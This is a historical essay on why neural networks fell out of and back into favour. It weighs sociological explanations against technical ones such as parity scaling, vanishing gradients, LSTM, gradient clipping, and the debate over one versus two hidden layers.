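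This reply explains SRI fairly well but not Widrow, who moved to engineering work that did not benefit symbolic AI and gave the training problem as his main reason. Rosenblatt fits the sociological account best. He kept working on perceptrons through the late 1960s, including Tobermory, which was meant to see, hear and speak, but he could not get money for a large project. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

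Another problem is that the theory behind the argument rules out the main rival explanation in advance. Olazaran holds that the outcome of a dispute decides which side is technically superior, so technical superiority can't explain the outcome. On this view, no interview or document could show that neural networks lost because they didn't work. His interviews are more useful than this principle, and several of them support the technical explanation.

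The contest for support better explains why nobody replaced the researchers who left. When Paul Werbos worked out how to train hidden layers in the early 1970s, Minsky was not interested, and there was no community of neural-network researchers to take up the idea. Stephen Grossberg, a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, later complained of Minsky and Papert's "intellectual indifference and political hostility" to his discoveries. At a 1986 neural-network meeting in Snowbird, Utah, a speaker mentioned work Widrow had done in 1963, and Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody there knew him.

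In the revival of the 1980s, most new researchers took up neural networks before the large funding programmes began. By one count, the number of researchers in the field grew from about 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988, and a conference in San Diego in 1987 drew 1,500 people. ARPA, by then called DARPA, began studying the field only in October 1987. The study led to a proposal for $390 million over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million over 28 months, with work due to start by July 1989. Smaller sums had helped earlier, including Charles Smith's support for David Rumelhart's group. Olazaran himself treats the growth as a consequence of the renewed debate over neural networks. The new training method is the most obvious reason the debate revived.

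### Would small successes scale?

Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had claimed that backpropagation found solutions "in virtually every case" and that the pessimism about multilayer networks was misplaced. Minsky and Papert responded in an epilogue they added to *Perceptrons* in 1988. They argued that backpropagation was still hill-climbing, which had always worked on easy problems but almost always became impractical on large ones, so successes on small problems proved little.

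Minsky and Papert took an example from the 1986 work. A network with four inputs had learned parity after seeing each of the 16 possible patterns 2,825 times, or 45,200 presentations in all. They wrote that nobody could tell whether this was a good or a bad result without knowing why it took so many presentations.

Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, measured how the time needed to learn parity grew as the number of inputs rose from two to eight. Each network had one output and one hidden layer with twice as many units as inputs. They changed the weights after each pattern and stopped when the output was within 0.1 of the correct answer for every pattern. For networks with up to five inputs, they searched for the best step size, starting weights and momentum (which carries part of the previous weight change into the next), running each combination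 10,000 times. The larger networks took so long to train that they ran them only a few hundred times. They did not optimise the settings for seven and eight inputs, and considered those two training times accurate only to within about 50 per cent.

| Inputs | Average number of presentations | Presentations of each pattern | Presentations divided by 4ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 24 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 265 | 33 | 4.1 |
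| 4 | 1,200 | 75 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 130 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 310 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 100,000 | 800 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 500,000 | 2,000 | 7.6 |

Each extra input doubles the number of patterns, so some increase is inevitable. But the network also had to see each pattern about twice as often, so the total number of presentations roughly quadrupled. If this continued, a network with 20 inputs would need about 8 trillion presentations. Tesauro and Janssens warned that they couldn't safely extrapolate from such small networks, but they concluded that earlier enthusiasm had been too optimistic and that learning arbitrarily complicated functions was still "effectively intractable".

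Minsky and Papert were right about the trend on parity. Their example made the method look worse than it was, since tuned networks with four inputs needed about 1,200 presentations on average, compared with 45,200 in their example. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Tesauro and Janssens used more hidden units and an average that gives extra weight to quick runs. Still, better tuning makes little difference when the number of presentations quadruples with each added input.

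Parity is also close to a worst case. Knowing seven of eight inputs gives no information about the answer, so a network that uses only some of the inputs can do no better than guessing. Tesauro and Janssens chose it for this reason, and recommended backpropagation only for problems of low order, where a few inputs already provide a clue. Many practical problems seem to be of low order. A few letters give a good deal of information about how to pronounce an English word, for example, and in 1986 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to do it. It had 203 inputs and 80 hidden units. After 50,000 training cycles it was 95 per cent accurate on its training text and 78 per cent accurate on a continuation it had not seen. It needed fewer steps than seven-input parity, although it did not have to be perfect.

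Minsky and Papert's general complaint in 1988 was that nobody knew which problems backpropagation could solve with a reasonable amount of computation. This was fair, and the measurements on parity did not settle the question. The new epilogue to their book repeated some of their objections from 1969 but did not stop the revival. Neural networks now had a training method as well as more supporters, so the different reception is consistent with both the technical and the sociological explanation.

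### The reviewers of the 1990s

The evidence for a contest during the second decline is mainly the NIPS organisers' remark of 2000 about papers with "neural networks" in the title. Simard and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks and variational methods (both ways of calculating with probabilities) were positively correlated with acceptance, as were support vector machines. They gave no figures and were repeating the organisers, so it is hard to know how large the effect was.

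Even a large effect would not prove that the reviewers were prejudiced. Suppose they judged only quality, and accepted 40 per cent of strong papers and 20 per cent of weak ones. If half of the papers on neural networks were strong, the reviewers would accept 30 per cent of them. If good researchers then moved to other subjects and only a quarter of the papers were strong, the figure would fall to 25 per cent even though the reviewers' standards hadn't changed. A fair test would compare papers of similar quality with and without the words in the title, and the NIPS remark doesn't include that comparison.

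Interest in neural networks had been falling since about the mid-1990s, so reviewers' attitudes in 2000 can't show what started the decline. By then reviewers had some technical reasons for caution. In a comparison Simard and colleagues published in 2003, the best support vector machine made fewer errors on handwritten digits than any of the earlier neural networks listed, though only by a tenth of a percentage point.

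Simard and colleagues themselves instead attributed the slowdown to a belief that neural networks needed "arcane black magic" to get the best results. They also believed that engineers had avoided convolutional networks because these were complicated to program. Both explanations concern the method, although Simard and colleagues had more reason than most to blame the referees. Hinton's later list of what had gone wrong was also technical. Grossberg, by contrast, blamed particular opponents for the first decline.

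Participants' memories need to be treated with caution, whichever explanation they support. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog warn that histories written by machine-learning practitioners tend to give too much space to the author's own work and can spread false claims. Hinton's list is partly self-serving, since it implies that he had been working on the right method all along. But he included mistakes made by neural-network researchers, which makes it more credible than a simple complaint about neglect.

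Support from outside the mainstream helped some people carry on. Canadian funding helped Hinton's group in the 2000s much as the ONR had helped in the 1950s, when a single patron let a small group pursue an unpopular idea. However, Hinton's group won over most of the field only after neural networks began to win contests. The speed of the change in 2012 suggests that most sceptics had been waiting for better results.

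Reviewers therefore probably turned against neural networks at first because the results were disappointing. Their opposition could still have prolonged the decline by driving students away, leaving fewer people to improve the method.

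## The case that gradients vanished or exploded in deep networks

One technical explanation for the disappointing results of the 1990s is that backpropagation gave the early layers of a deep network almost no usable signal. In the earlier two-weight example, only one sigmoid slope shrank the gradient, but in a deep network many such factors multiply together.

### A long product

Let zᵢ be the weighted sum that enters hidden unit i, and let δᵢ be the rate at which the error changes with zᵢ. Backpropagation computes δᵢ, the unit's error signal, from the error signals of the n units in the layer above:

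δᵢ = f′(zᵢ) × (w₁ᵢδ₁ + w₂ᵢδ₂ + … + wₙᵢδₙ)

Here f′(zᵢ) is the slope of the activation function at zᵢ, and w₁ᵢ is the weight from unit i to the first unit above. The gradient for a weight into unit i is δᵢ times the input that the weight multiplies.

To go back several layers, backpropagation applies the formula repeatedly. Put the weights leading into layer 2 in a matrix (a table of numbers) W₂, and the slopes of the units in layer 1 along the diagonal of another matrix, D₁. In a network with four hidden layers, the error signals in the first are

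δ⁽¹⁾ = D₁W₂ᵀ × D₂W₃ᵀ × D₃W₄ᵀ × δ⁽⁴⁾

The small T means swapping the matrix's rows and columns, because the signals now travel backward. Each extra hidden layer adds one matrix of slopes and one of weights.

Suppose the activation function's steepest slope is s, and each weight matrix can lengthen a vector by at most a factor of m. If s × m is below 1, the vector of error signals gets shorter at every step back through the network, so the gradient shrinks exponentially with depth. If s × m is above 1, the gradient can grow exponentially, but it may still shrink, since many units may be on flatter parts of their activation curves.

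| Factor per layer | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00000095 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 638 million |

In a chain of single sigmoid units with weights of 1, each layer multiplies the error signal by at most 0.25, so at most about one millionth of it is left after ten layers. The signal can instead grow by a factor of 1.5 per layer if each layer has 20 units, every weight is 0.3 and biases keep every sigmoid at its steepest point, since 20 × 0.3 × 1/4 = 1.5.

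A vanishing gradient leaves the first layers close to their random starting weights. The last layers still learn, but they must use the arbitrary features the first layers compute. An exploding gradient produces steps so large that the weights jump past any good setting.

### Why larger weights don't help

With a slope of 1/4, a weight above 4 would make the factor larger than 1. But a larger weight also increases the sum entering the unit, which moves the unit towards the flat end of the sigmoid. The next table shows this for a unit with no bias that receives a value of 0.5 from the unit below.

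| Weight | Sum entering the unit | Slope | Weight × slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.149 | 0.447 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.141 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

In *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, Hochreiter proved that for any fixed nonzero incoming value, the factor by which each layer scales the signal peaks at one weight and falls towards zero as the weight grows beyond it. Here the peak is at a weight of about 3.1, and ten layers at that weight would still leave only about one three-thousandth of the signal.

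A bias can move a unit back to the steep part of its curve, but only for some examples. With a weight of 8 and a bias of −4, the unit multiplies the gradient by 2 when the incoming value is 0.5 and by 0.3 when it is 0.9. The network would then enlarge the gradient for some inputs and shrink it for others.

Adding units does not reliably prevent vanishing gradients. The error reaches an early unit along many paths, and each path contributes a product of weights and slopes. Some products are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, although Hochreiter notes that the typical size of the total rises with the number of units. The remedies that eventually worked in ordinary deep networks, such as better starting weights and ReLU, kept the factors close to 1.

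### Depth in time

Researchers first noticed the problem in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and feed the outputs of their hidden units back in as inputs at the next step. To train one, a program unfolds it in time, treating each step as another layer, and runs ordinary backpropagation. A network with one recurrent layer that reads 100 symbols therefore behaves like a network with about 100 layers. Most other networks around 1990 had one or two hidden layers, and their gradients shrank only mildly.

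An unfolded recurrent network also uses the same weight matrix in every layer, so any tendency to shrink or enlarge the error signal repeats from layer to layer. In an ordinary network, a layer that enlarges the signal can make up for one that shrinks it.

Sharing weights across time steps also hides the problem. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, write the gradient for a shared weight as a sum of contributions, one from each earlier step. If the signal halves at each step, the contribution from 20 steps back is about a millionth the size of the most recent one. The total may look like a normal size, but it comes almost entirely from the last few steps, so the network learns short-range patterns and misses long-range ones. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, doesn't help because it enlarges all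 the contributions equally.

### Hochreiter's thesis

Hochreiter's diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991), gave the first full analysis of vanishing and exploding gradients. He wrote it in German at the Technical University of Munich, under Schmidhuber's supervision. He investigated why recurrent networks were so slow to learn to retain an input for later use. He found that a weight's influence on the output depends on a product of other weights and activation function slopes, and that this product shrinks or grows exponentially with the number of steps.

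He set all starting weights at random between −0.2 and 0.2, and found that unit outputs mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, where the average slope of the sigmoid is 0.22. In a network of 16 recurrent units with these values, each step back would leave roughly a tenth of the error signal, so nine steps would leave about a billionth. People had good reason to start with small weights, since large ones could commit the network to extreme values that training would have to undo.

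Hochreiter tried two remedies. The first, based on an idea of Schmidhuber's, shortened the sequence. One network learns to predict the next input and passes a second network only the inputs it fails to predict, so the second network has far fewer steps to look back over. Schmidhuber, in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), describes such a system as the first way of overcoming the problem, and he says the problem motivated all his group's deep-learning research in the 1990s and 2000s. The method needs sequences with a good deal of predictable structure.

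The other remedy was a special unit that kept the error signal constant. It was linear, so its slope never changed, and it fed its output back to itself through a fixed weight of 1, which made the factor at every step exactly 1. In the hardest test, the network read 101 symbols and then had to report which of two possible symbols had started the sequence. The other 100 symbols were in random order. In 29 of 30 runs, the network got within 0.4 of the target of 0 or 1 after at most 4,800 sequences. That standard is lenient, and the network was given some help, including extra inputs that marked its position in the sequence, but it learned to carry information across 100 steps.

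The thesis has no direct comparison with an ordinary recurrent network over 100 steps. Hochreiter explained that he did not have enough computing time for all the comparisons he wanted, since some runs took up to a week on a shared workstation. He did train an ordinary network with one hidden unit on a similar task with a gap of about ten steps. It learned after 50,000 sequences, or after 5,000 with a learning rate ten times higher.

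### Storing one bit

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, argued that the problem went beyond a bad choice of weights. They wanted a network with a memory to store information for any length of time, ignore irrelevant inputs in the meantime, and learn to do both in a reasonable time. They showed that the first two requirements conflict with the third.

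Their example was a single tanh unit connected to itself. If the weight of that connection is above 1, the unit has two stable states, one positive and one negative, so it can store one bit. With a weight of 1.25, the stable states are at about +0.71 and −0.71. A large input can push the unit from one state to the other, but after a small disturbance it returns to the state it was in.

This drift back makes the memory reliable. Near a stable state the slope of tanh is about 0.50, and multiplying it by the weight gives 0.62, so a disturbance shrinks to 62 per cent of its size at every step. But backpropagation also multiplies the error signal by 0.62 at every step, because this factor is how much a small change at one step alters the unit at the next. After 20 steps the error signal has shrunk about 15,000-fold. A weight of 2 makes the memory more robust, but the factor drops to 0.17 and the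 gradient vanishes much faster.

Bengio and his co-authors proved a general version for networks that store information in stable states. As long as the network holds its state reliably, the gradient with respect to that state goes to zero over time. Disturbances can grow if the network is outside the region where they shrink, and a little noise may then erase the memory.

They then tried to train the single unit. The first three inputs were adjustable and carried the information, and the rest of a 20-step sequence was noise. They ran 18 trials for each combination of noise level and starting weight, and training rarely succeeded with strong noise or a small starting weight. When they fixed the noise and the starting weight and made the sequences longer, success became extremely rare, although the network only had to learn a suitable value for each of the first few inputs.

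A second set of experiments compared six training methods on three tasks. One was this one-bit task, the latch problem. In the two-sequence task, a network of five units had to tell which of two short patterns had opened a long noisy sequence. The third task was to compute the parity of a whole sequence. Ordinary backpropagation did worse as the sequences grew longer. Simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse setting to escape local minima, did well on all three tasks but took about ten times as long as the other methods. The only other method to solve parity replaced the smooth units with thresholds and passed a crude substitute for the gradient back through them.

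These tasks turned out to be easier than they looked. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, drew weights at random between −100 and 100 until a network classified all 100 training sequences correctly. Their sequences were 500 to 600 steps long, far longer than those in most earlier experiments.

| Task | Result in 1994 | Random guesses needed |
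|---|---|---|
| Latch | 1,600 trials, several methods | 6 |
| Two-sequence, three informative inputs | 6,400 trials, 6 per cent error, best method | 68,000 |
| Parity, 25 to 50 steps in 1994 | 810,000 trials, no errors, simulated annealing | 2,906 without noise, 41,400 with noise |

The two columns count slightly different things, since a guess is a complete set of weights and a trial in 1994 was one sequence run through the network. Still, guessing did remarkably well on two of the three tasks. The latch problem has three adjustable numbers, and getting their signs right is almost enough, so one guess in eight has a good chance of solving it.

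The result makes gradient descent look worse, since it struggled with a problem that six guesses could solve. The result also weakens the 1994 comparison of the alternatives, because a method could do well on such tasks without being useful on larger ones. Schmidhuber and his co-authors said that guessing is hopeless for networks with many weights.

### A memory cell with gates

In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), which developed the constant unit of the 1991 thesis. Its central part is a memory cell that updates by addition:

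new content = old content + input gate × incoming signal

The cell's old content enters with a weight of exactly 1 and passes through no sigmoid. A small change in the content at one step therefore changes the content by the same amount at the next step and 1,000 steps later. This lets the error signal travel back along the cell without shrinking or growing, though it can still shrink when it leaves the cell and passes through other units.

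A cell that only adds also accumulates irrelevant inputs, a weakness the thesis had already identified. Suppose a cell holds the value 1 and then receives 100 irrelevant inputs of size 0.1, with random signs. Their sum will typically be about 1 in size, as large as the stored value. The input gate, a sigmoid unit with its own weights, prevents this by learning when to let new information in. If it stays at 0.01 during the irrelevant inputs, their total effect is about 0.01. An output gate works the same way, controlling when the cell influences the rest of the network.

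The gates also let LSTM avoid the 1994 argument, which assumed that a network protects its memory by pulling disturbed values back to a stable state. An LSTM cell instead keeps whatever value it has, and its gates block noise.

Hochreiter compared methods on a task in which a network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and predicts the next one. The last symbol is always the same as the first, so the network has to remember the first. Real-time recurrent learning is another way to compute the gradient of a recurrent network. Schmidhuber's sequence chunker passes on only unpredicted inputs.

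| Method | Steps to remember | Successful runs | Training sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning | 4 | 78 per cent | 1,043,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | none | more than 5,000,000 |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | none | more than 5,000,000 |
| Sequence chunker | 100 | 33 per cent | 32,400 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100 per cent | 5,040 |

In a harder version of the task with random symbols in the middle, LSTM needed about 30,000 training sequences to bridge 50 steps and 49,000 to bridge 1,000. Learning time grew slowly even though the number of weights rose from 364 to 6,064 over the same range.

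The inventors of the winning method made the comparison themselves, using artificial tasks. Ordinary networks also didn't always fail at ten steps, since one in the thesis learned to bridge a gap of about that length. That network had to give only one answer at the end, while the later ones had to predict every symbol, which probably explains the difference. The limit of ordinary training depended on the task, but across a gap of 100 steps it never succeeded and the winning method always did, a difference too large for tuning to explain.

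### Clipping

LSTM deals with vanishing gradients better than with exploding ones, since the gradient can still grow on paths outside the memory cell. In 2013, Pascanu and colleagues proposed gradient clipping as a remedy for explosions. The program treats the gradient as an arrow with one coordinate for each weight. If the arrow is longer than a chosen limit, the program shortens it to that limit, which limits the size of the step without changing its direction.

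For example, a linear unit that starts at 1 and multiplies its value by a weight w at each of 50 steps outputs w⁵⁰. If the target is 1, a weight of 1 is correct.

At w = 1.1 the output is 117 and the gradient is about 621,000. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent would move the weight from 1.1 to about −6,200, and the next gradient would be too large to store as a standard 64-bit floating-point number. Clipping the gradient to a length of 1 would move the weight to 1.09 instead.

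At w = 0.8 the output is nearly zero and the gradient is about −0.0009, so the weight rises by less than 0.00001. Clipping helps only when gradients explode, and it makes no difference here because the gradient is already below the limit.

The rule needs hardly any computation and would have run easily on the computers of 1990.

### Is a small gradient really the trouble?

One objection to this explanation is that better scaling would fix vanishing gradients, so the more serious problem is something else. In an ordinary deep network every layer has its own weights, so if the first layer's gradient is a million times too small, the program could give that layer a learning rate a million times higher.

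In 1994, Bengio and colleagues tested six training methods, including a form of rescaling called pseudo-Newton optimisation, which gives each weight its own learning rate. It estimates how sharply the error curves as that weight changes and takes larger steps where the curve is flatter. It consistently beat ordinary backpropagation on all three tasks. They then extended this method by scaling the contribution from each time step separately, so that distant steps could count as much as recent ones, and this seemed to work better still. Both methods eased the problem, but their results got worse as the sequences grew longer.

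One reason is conditioning, which describes how unequally the error surface curves in different directions. If it curves a million times more sharply in one direction than in another, gradient descent with a step size that suits the sharp direction needs about 700,000 steps to cover half the distance to the minimum along the flat one. Giving every weight its own learning rate helps only if the flat directions line up with single weights, but often they are combinations of many weights.

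Long products of matrices tend to scale a gradient very unequally in different directions. If a matrix leaves one direction unchanged and multiplies another by 0.8, then after 50 applications the gradient as a whole has not vanished, but its component in the second direction has shrunk to about 0.00001 of its original size. No single learning rate for the layer can suit both directions.

The other reason is loss of information. The product that carries the error signal back also determines how much a small change in an early layer affects the later ones. If two images produce values that differ by 0.1 in an early layer, and each of the next ten layers multiplies the difference by 1/4, they end up differing by about 0.0000001, which is close to the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic. The last layer then has almost no information that distinguishes the two images, and enlarging the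 gradient does not restore it.

As Hochreiter described the vanishing gradient, a recurrent network that resists noise usually squeezes its possible internal states into a smaller and smaller region, so the information they hold fades with time. The information lasts only if each step preserves the region's volume, as the LSTM cell does for its single stored value.

The objection is therefore right that gradient size is only part of the problem. But poor conditioning and lost information come from the same long product, so they refine the original explanation more than they replace it. They also help explain why the lasting remedies changed the network or its starting weights instead of just enlarging the gradient.

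### Who knew about it

Hochreiter's thesis was only a diploma thesis, written in German. The 1994 paper was in English and appeared in a major journal, but it was about recurrent networks. Its conclusion briefly noted that related problems might occur in ordinary deep networks, since an unfolded recurrent network is a very deep network with shared weights. Credit for the discovery was also unsettled. Pascanu and his co-authors wrote in 2013 that the 1994 paper had introduced exploding gradients, although Hochreiter had described both exponential growth and decay three years before that paper. Bengio had acknowledged in the 1999 chapter that Hochreiter was the first to show the decay.

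Specialists in recurrent networks knew the problem well. In 1999, Schmidhuber and colleagues referred to numerous recent papers on it and named several groups that had proposed remedies. Salah El Hihi and Bengio again traced the difficulty to the matrix product in their 1995 paper, *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*. They and a group at the University of Maryland used connections with long time delays, which shorten the product. If each step halves the signal, 100 steps leave almost nothing, but ten jumps of ten steps, each halving it once, leave about a thousandth.

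The groups named in the chapter worked on sequences and were a small part of a large field. Critics of the explanation say that few researchers outside this circle cited the problem in the 1990s. Hinton's retrospective list of the real causes also supports their view. By contrast, Hanada's undergraduate lecture notes, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), present the vanishing gradient as a general problem of deep networks, well before they cover recurrent networks.

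Vanishing gradients could have damaged the field even if no one had identified them, because researchers who added hidden layers and got poor results could give up on depth without knowing the cause. But vanishing gradients do not explain the dismissal of the networks most people used, which had one or two hidden layers. In those networks, the error signal shrinks only modestly, and somewhat longer training or a higher learning rate for the early layers can compensate. Vanishing gradients were therefore not the main reason support vector machines overtook these networks.

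The dates also fit the explanation poorly. LSTM offered a working remedy for sequences in 1997, yet neural networks kept losing favour for about another decade. Ordinary deep networks got a similar remedy much later, when residual connections gave them an additive path for the error signal like LSTM's. Until then, most researchers knew of no published cure for those networks, and had little reason to look for one if they had already concluded that extra hidden layers were not worth having.

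## The case that added hidden layers seemed pointless

A careful researcher in the early 1990s had good reasons to stop at one hidden layer. Mathematicians had just proved that one was enough to represent almost any function, and the experiments that compared one hidden layer with two had found little difference. Extra layers also took more computation and were harder to train.

### One hidden layer is enough in principle

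In the mid-1980s a single hidden layer looked seriously limited. Each threshold unit divides the inputs with a flat boundary. If the output unit switches on only when every hidden unit is on, the network picks out one convex region, a shape without dents or gaps. A second hidden layer can combine several convex regions into any shape, so people assumed that complicated problems needed two hidden layers.

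In *Neural Net and Traditional Classifiers* (1988), Huang and Lippmann showed that this was too pessimistic. They chose the weights of networks with one hidden layer by hand to make them pick out two separate regions at once, as well as ten other complicated shapes. They suspected that such networks could form any shape but knew of no general proof.

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, supplied one. A network with one hidden layer of N sigmoid units and a linear output computes

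G(x) = α₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + α₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + α_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

x is the list of inputs, w₁·x + b₁ is the weighted sum entering the first hidden unit plus its bias, and α₁ is the weight from that unit to the output. Cybenko proved that for any continuous function f of inputs between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε above zero, there is some N and some choice of weights for which G(x) differs from f(x) by less than ε for every x. The activation function can be any continuous curve that approaches 0 at one end and 1 at the other.

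The result is easy to believe for a single input. A sigmoid with a very large weight is almost a step, so adding several together gives a staircase. Ten steps of height 0.1 stay within about 0.05 of a straight line from 0 to 1, and a hundred steps of height 0.01 stay within about 0.005. With steps up and down, a staircase can follow any continuous curve.

With several inputs, each step runs across the whole input space, and it is much less obvious that steps can add up to any shape. Cybenko proved that they can by contradiction, without constructing the network. He supposed that no network with one hidden layer could approximate a certain continuous function to any desired accuracy. A standard theorem then let him assign positive and negative weights to parts of the input space, not all zero, so that the weighted average of every possible hidden unit's output was zero. He made the sigmoids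 steeper and steeper until they became steps, and showed that the weights would all have to be zero, which contradicted the supposition.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, reached a similar result by a different route. They allowed activation functions with jumps, so their theorem also covered threshold units. They extended the result from continuous functions to practically all functions that arise in applications. For these functions, a network can make a large error as improbable as one likes. They concluded that the successes of neural networks so far were "not just flukes".

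Other theoretical work favoured a single hidden layer. Warren Sarle noted in a neural network FAQ that one-hidden-layer classifiers trained to minimise their error rate are universally consistent, meaning that they approach the lowest possible error as the amount of data grows, provided the number of hidden units grows at a suitable rate. Andrew Barron proved that, for a certain class of functions, the squared error of the best network with M hidden units falls in proportion to 1/M, however many inputs there are.

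Courses and textbooks soon included these theorems. In lecture notes from the University of Auckland, Riddle (1999) wrote that one hidden layer was enough for any bounded continuous function and two were enough for any function. In their textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) asked, if one sufficiently large hidden layer is adequate, "why would anyone ever use more?"

### What the theorems leave open

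The proofs by Cybenko and by Hornik and his colleagues assumed a "sufficiently large" hidden layer, but put no limit on the number of hidden units or the size of the weights. Cybenko strongly suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms" because of the curse of dimensionality. If a method divides the range of each input into ten parts and treats every combination separately, it has to deal with 10 cells for one input, 100 for two and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. Barron showed that some functions avoid this problem, but nobody could tell whether reading handwriting was one of them.

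Fitting a particular set of training examples takes fewer units. Huang and Lippmann cite a proof from Nils Nilsson's 1965 book that a network with M − 1 hidden units can divide M examples into two groups in any way, so 59,999 hidden units would be enough for 60,000 digits. But a network that can reproduce any labelling, including a random one, can easily overfit.

The theorems also guarantee only that good weights exist. Gradient descent may never reach them, as Riddle warned her students.

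Hornik and colleagues drew a practical conclusion that probably did more to discourage deeper networks than the theorem itself. If a network failed in an application, they wrote, the cause had to be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between the inputs and the target. This is correct, but the list omits too few hidden layers. A reader who followed it would respond to a failure by adding units to the one hidden layer or training longer.

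### Experiments with one and two hidden layers

Even if a second hidden layer was unnecessary in principle, it might have made learning easier, as Huang and Lippmann expected. In a network with one hidden layer, the boundary of each unit affects the output across the whole input space, so a small change that improves the output in one region can make it worse in another. A second hidden layer can keep the regions separate.

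The experiments covered nine problems, each with two inputs and two classes. Every network had 32 units in its first hidden layer, and the deeper networks also had a second hidden layer of two to eight units. Results were usually averaged over ten training runs, and training continued for up to 250,000 examples.

Networks with one hidden layer and networks with two did not differ significantly in error or training time. Problems that were hard for one were hard for the other, and both took more than 100,000 examples to learn complicated regions. On two of the nine problems, the deeper network separated regions that the shallower one had still not separated after 250,000 examples, but Huang and Lippmann thought this unimportant because the error rates were so close. The comparison favored the deeper networks, which had the same first hidden layer plus a second one. With one output and not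 counting biases, the shallower networks had 96 weights and the deeper ones had between 130 and 328.

De Villiers and Barnard (1993), in *Backpropagation neural nets with one and two hidden layers*, made a fairer comparison by giving both kinds of network about the same number of weights. A network with two inputs and one output has 85 weights, counting biases, whether it has one hidden layer of 21 units or two of seven units each. They generated many data sets, each made up of clusters of points in a plane, so that their results wouldn't depend on just one. They trained the networks by the conjugate gradient method, which uses the gradients from backpropagation but chooses better step directions and lengths than plain gradient descent.

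The networks with two hidden layers were more likely to end up in bad local minima but otherwise performed similarly to those with one. Reed and Marks add that the best solutions were about equally good, but the networks with one hidden layer had a lower average error and may have generalised better. Someone who trained a deeper network many times and kept the best result could therefore match the shallower one, but had no reason to expect to do better.

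These were respectable experiments, and the researchers did not overstate them, but they were few and small. Thomas, Petridis and colleagues (2017), in *Two Hidden Layers are Usually Better than One*, repeated the comparison on ten public data sets, matching the networks by their number of hidden units. Two hidden layers generalised better on nine of them, by varying amounts. Matching by units can give the networks different numbers of weights, so this doesn't contradict the 1993 result, but it does suggest that a second hidden layer was often worth trying, even on modest problems.

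### Backgammon

Tesauro and Sejnowski (1989), in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, trained networks on a much larger problem, scoring moves in the game. A program then chose the legal move with the highest score. Each network had 459 inputs, which described the position before and after a move. Gerald Tesauro, a strong player, provided the training targets by scoring moves in 3,202 positions. A typical training run took 100 to 200 hours on a workstation.

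They then measured how often networks with 24 units in each hidden layer chose the expert's preferred move in 1,000 new positions.

- One hidden layer was a few percentage points better than none.
- A second hidden layer brought a further, smaller improvement.
- A third made the network worse than one with two hidden layers, and slightly worse than one with a single hidden layer.

A network with no hidden units was only about 5 percentage points behind the best network with one hidden layer of 48 units. In the share of games won against Gammontool, a commercial program, the gap was wider, at 8 to 10 points. A researcher reading this in 1989 would have concluded that hidden units helped a little, a second hidden layer hardly mattered, and a third did harm.

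Tesauro's later backgammon system, described in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), used a single hidden layer and learned by playing against itself. It estimated each side's chance of winning, and training moved each estimate towards the next one in the game, so no expert had to score the moves. Tesauro compared networks with no hidden units to networks with one hidden layer of various sizes, and cited the theorem of Hornik and his colleagues to explain why one layer could suffice. On simple endgame positions, play improved steadily as he added hidden units.

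The method worked far better than Tesauro had expected. Starting with no knowledge beyond the rules, the networks became stronger than conventional commercial programs and than comparable networks trained on expert examples. There was little reason to blame the field's troubles on having too few layers, because Tesauro had achieved one of the field's most impressive results with one hidden layer and could improve the network by widening that layer.

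### Functions that need more layers

Researchers did know of cases where a single hidden layer was very inefficient, and Reed and Marks collected many of them. One is a "pinnacle", a function that is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. A network with two hidden layers needs only four units to approximate it to any accuracy. With one hidden layer, the number of units needed is inversely proportional to the largest error allowed at any point, so reducing that error from 0.1 to 0.001 takes about a hundred times as many units.

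Other examples come from functions whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. A single hidden layer of 2ⁿ threshold units can compute any such function of n inputs by giving each possible input pattern its own unit. With two hidden layers, the number of units needed is at most proportional to 2^(n/2). For 20 inputs, that is 1,048,576 units with one hidden layer and at most a constant times 1,024 with two.

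The benefit of adding hidden layers can shrink quickly. For example, a network with d hidden layers of threshold units can compute the parity of n inputs with a number of units proportional to d × n^(1/d). If the constant of proportionality is 1, a network with 400 inputs uses 400 units with one hidden layer, 40 with two, 22 with three and 18 with four, so nearly all of the saving comes from adding the second layer.

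Depth can also keep weights small. A network with one hidden layer may need enormous weights to compute a function, while a network with another layer can often compute it with moderate weights and some extra units. This mattered to anyone who wanted to build networks in hardware with limited precision.

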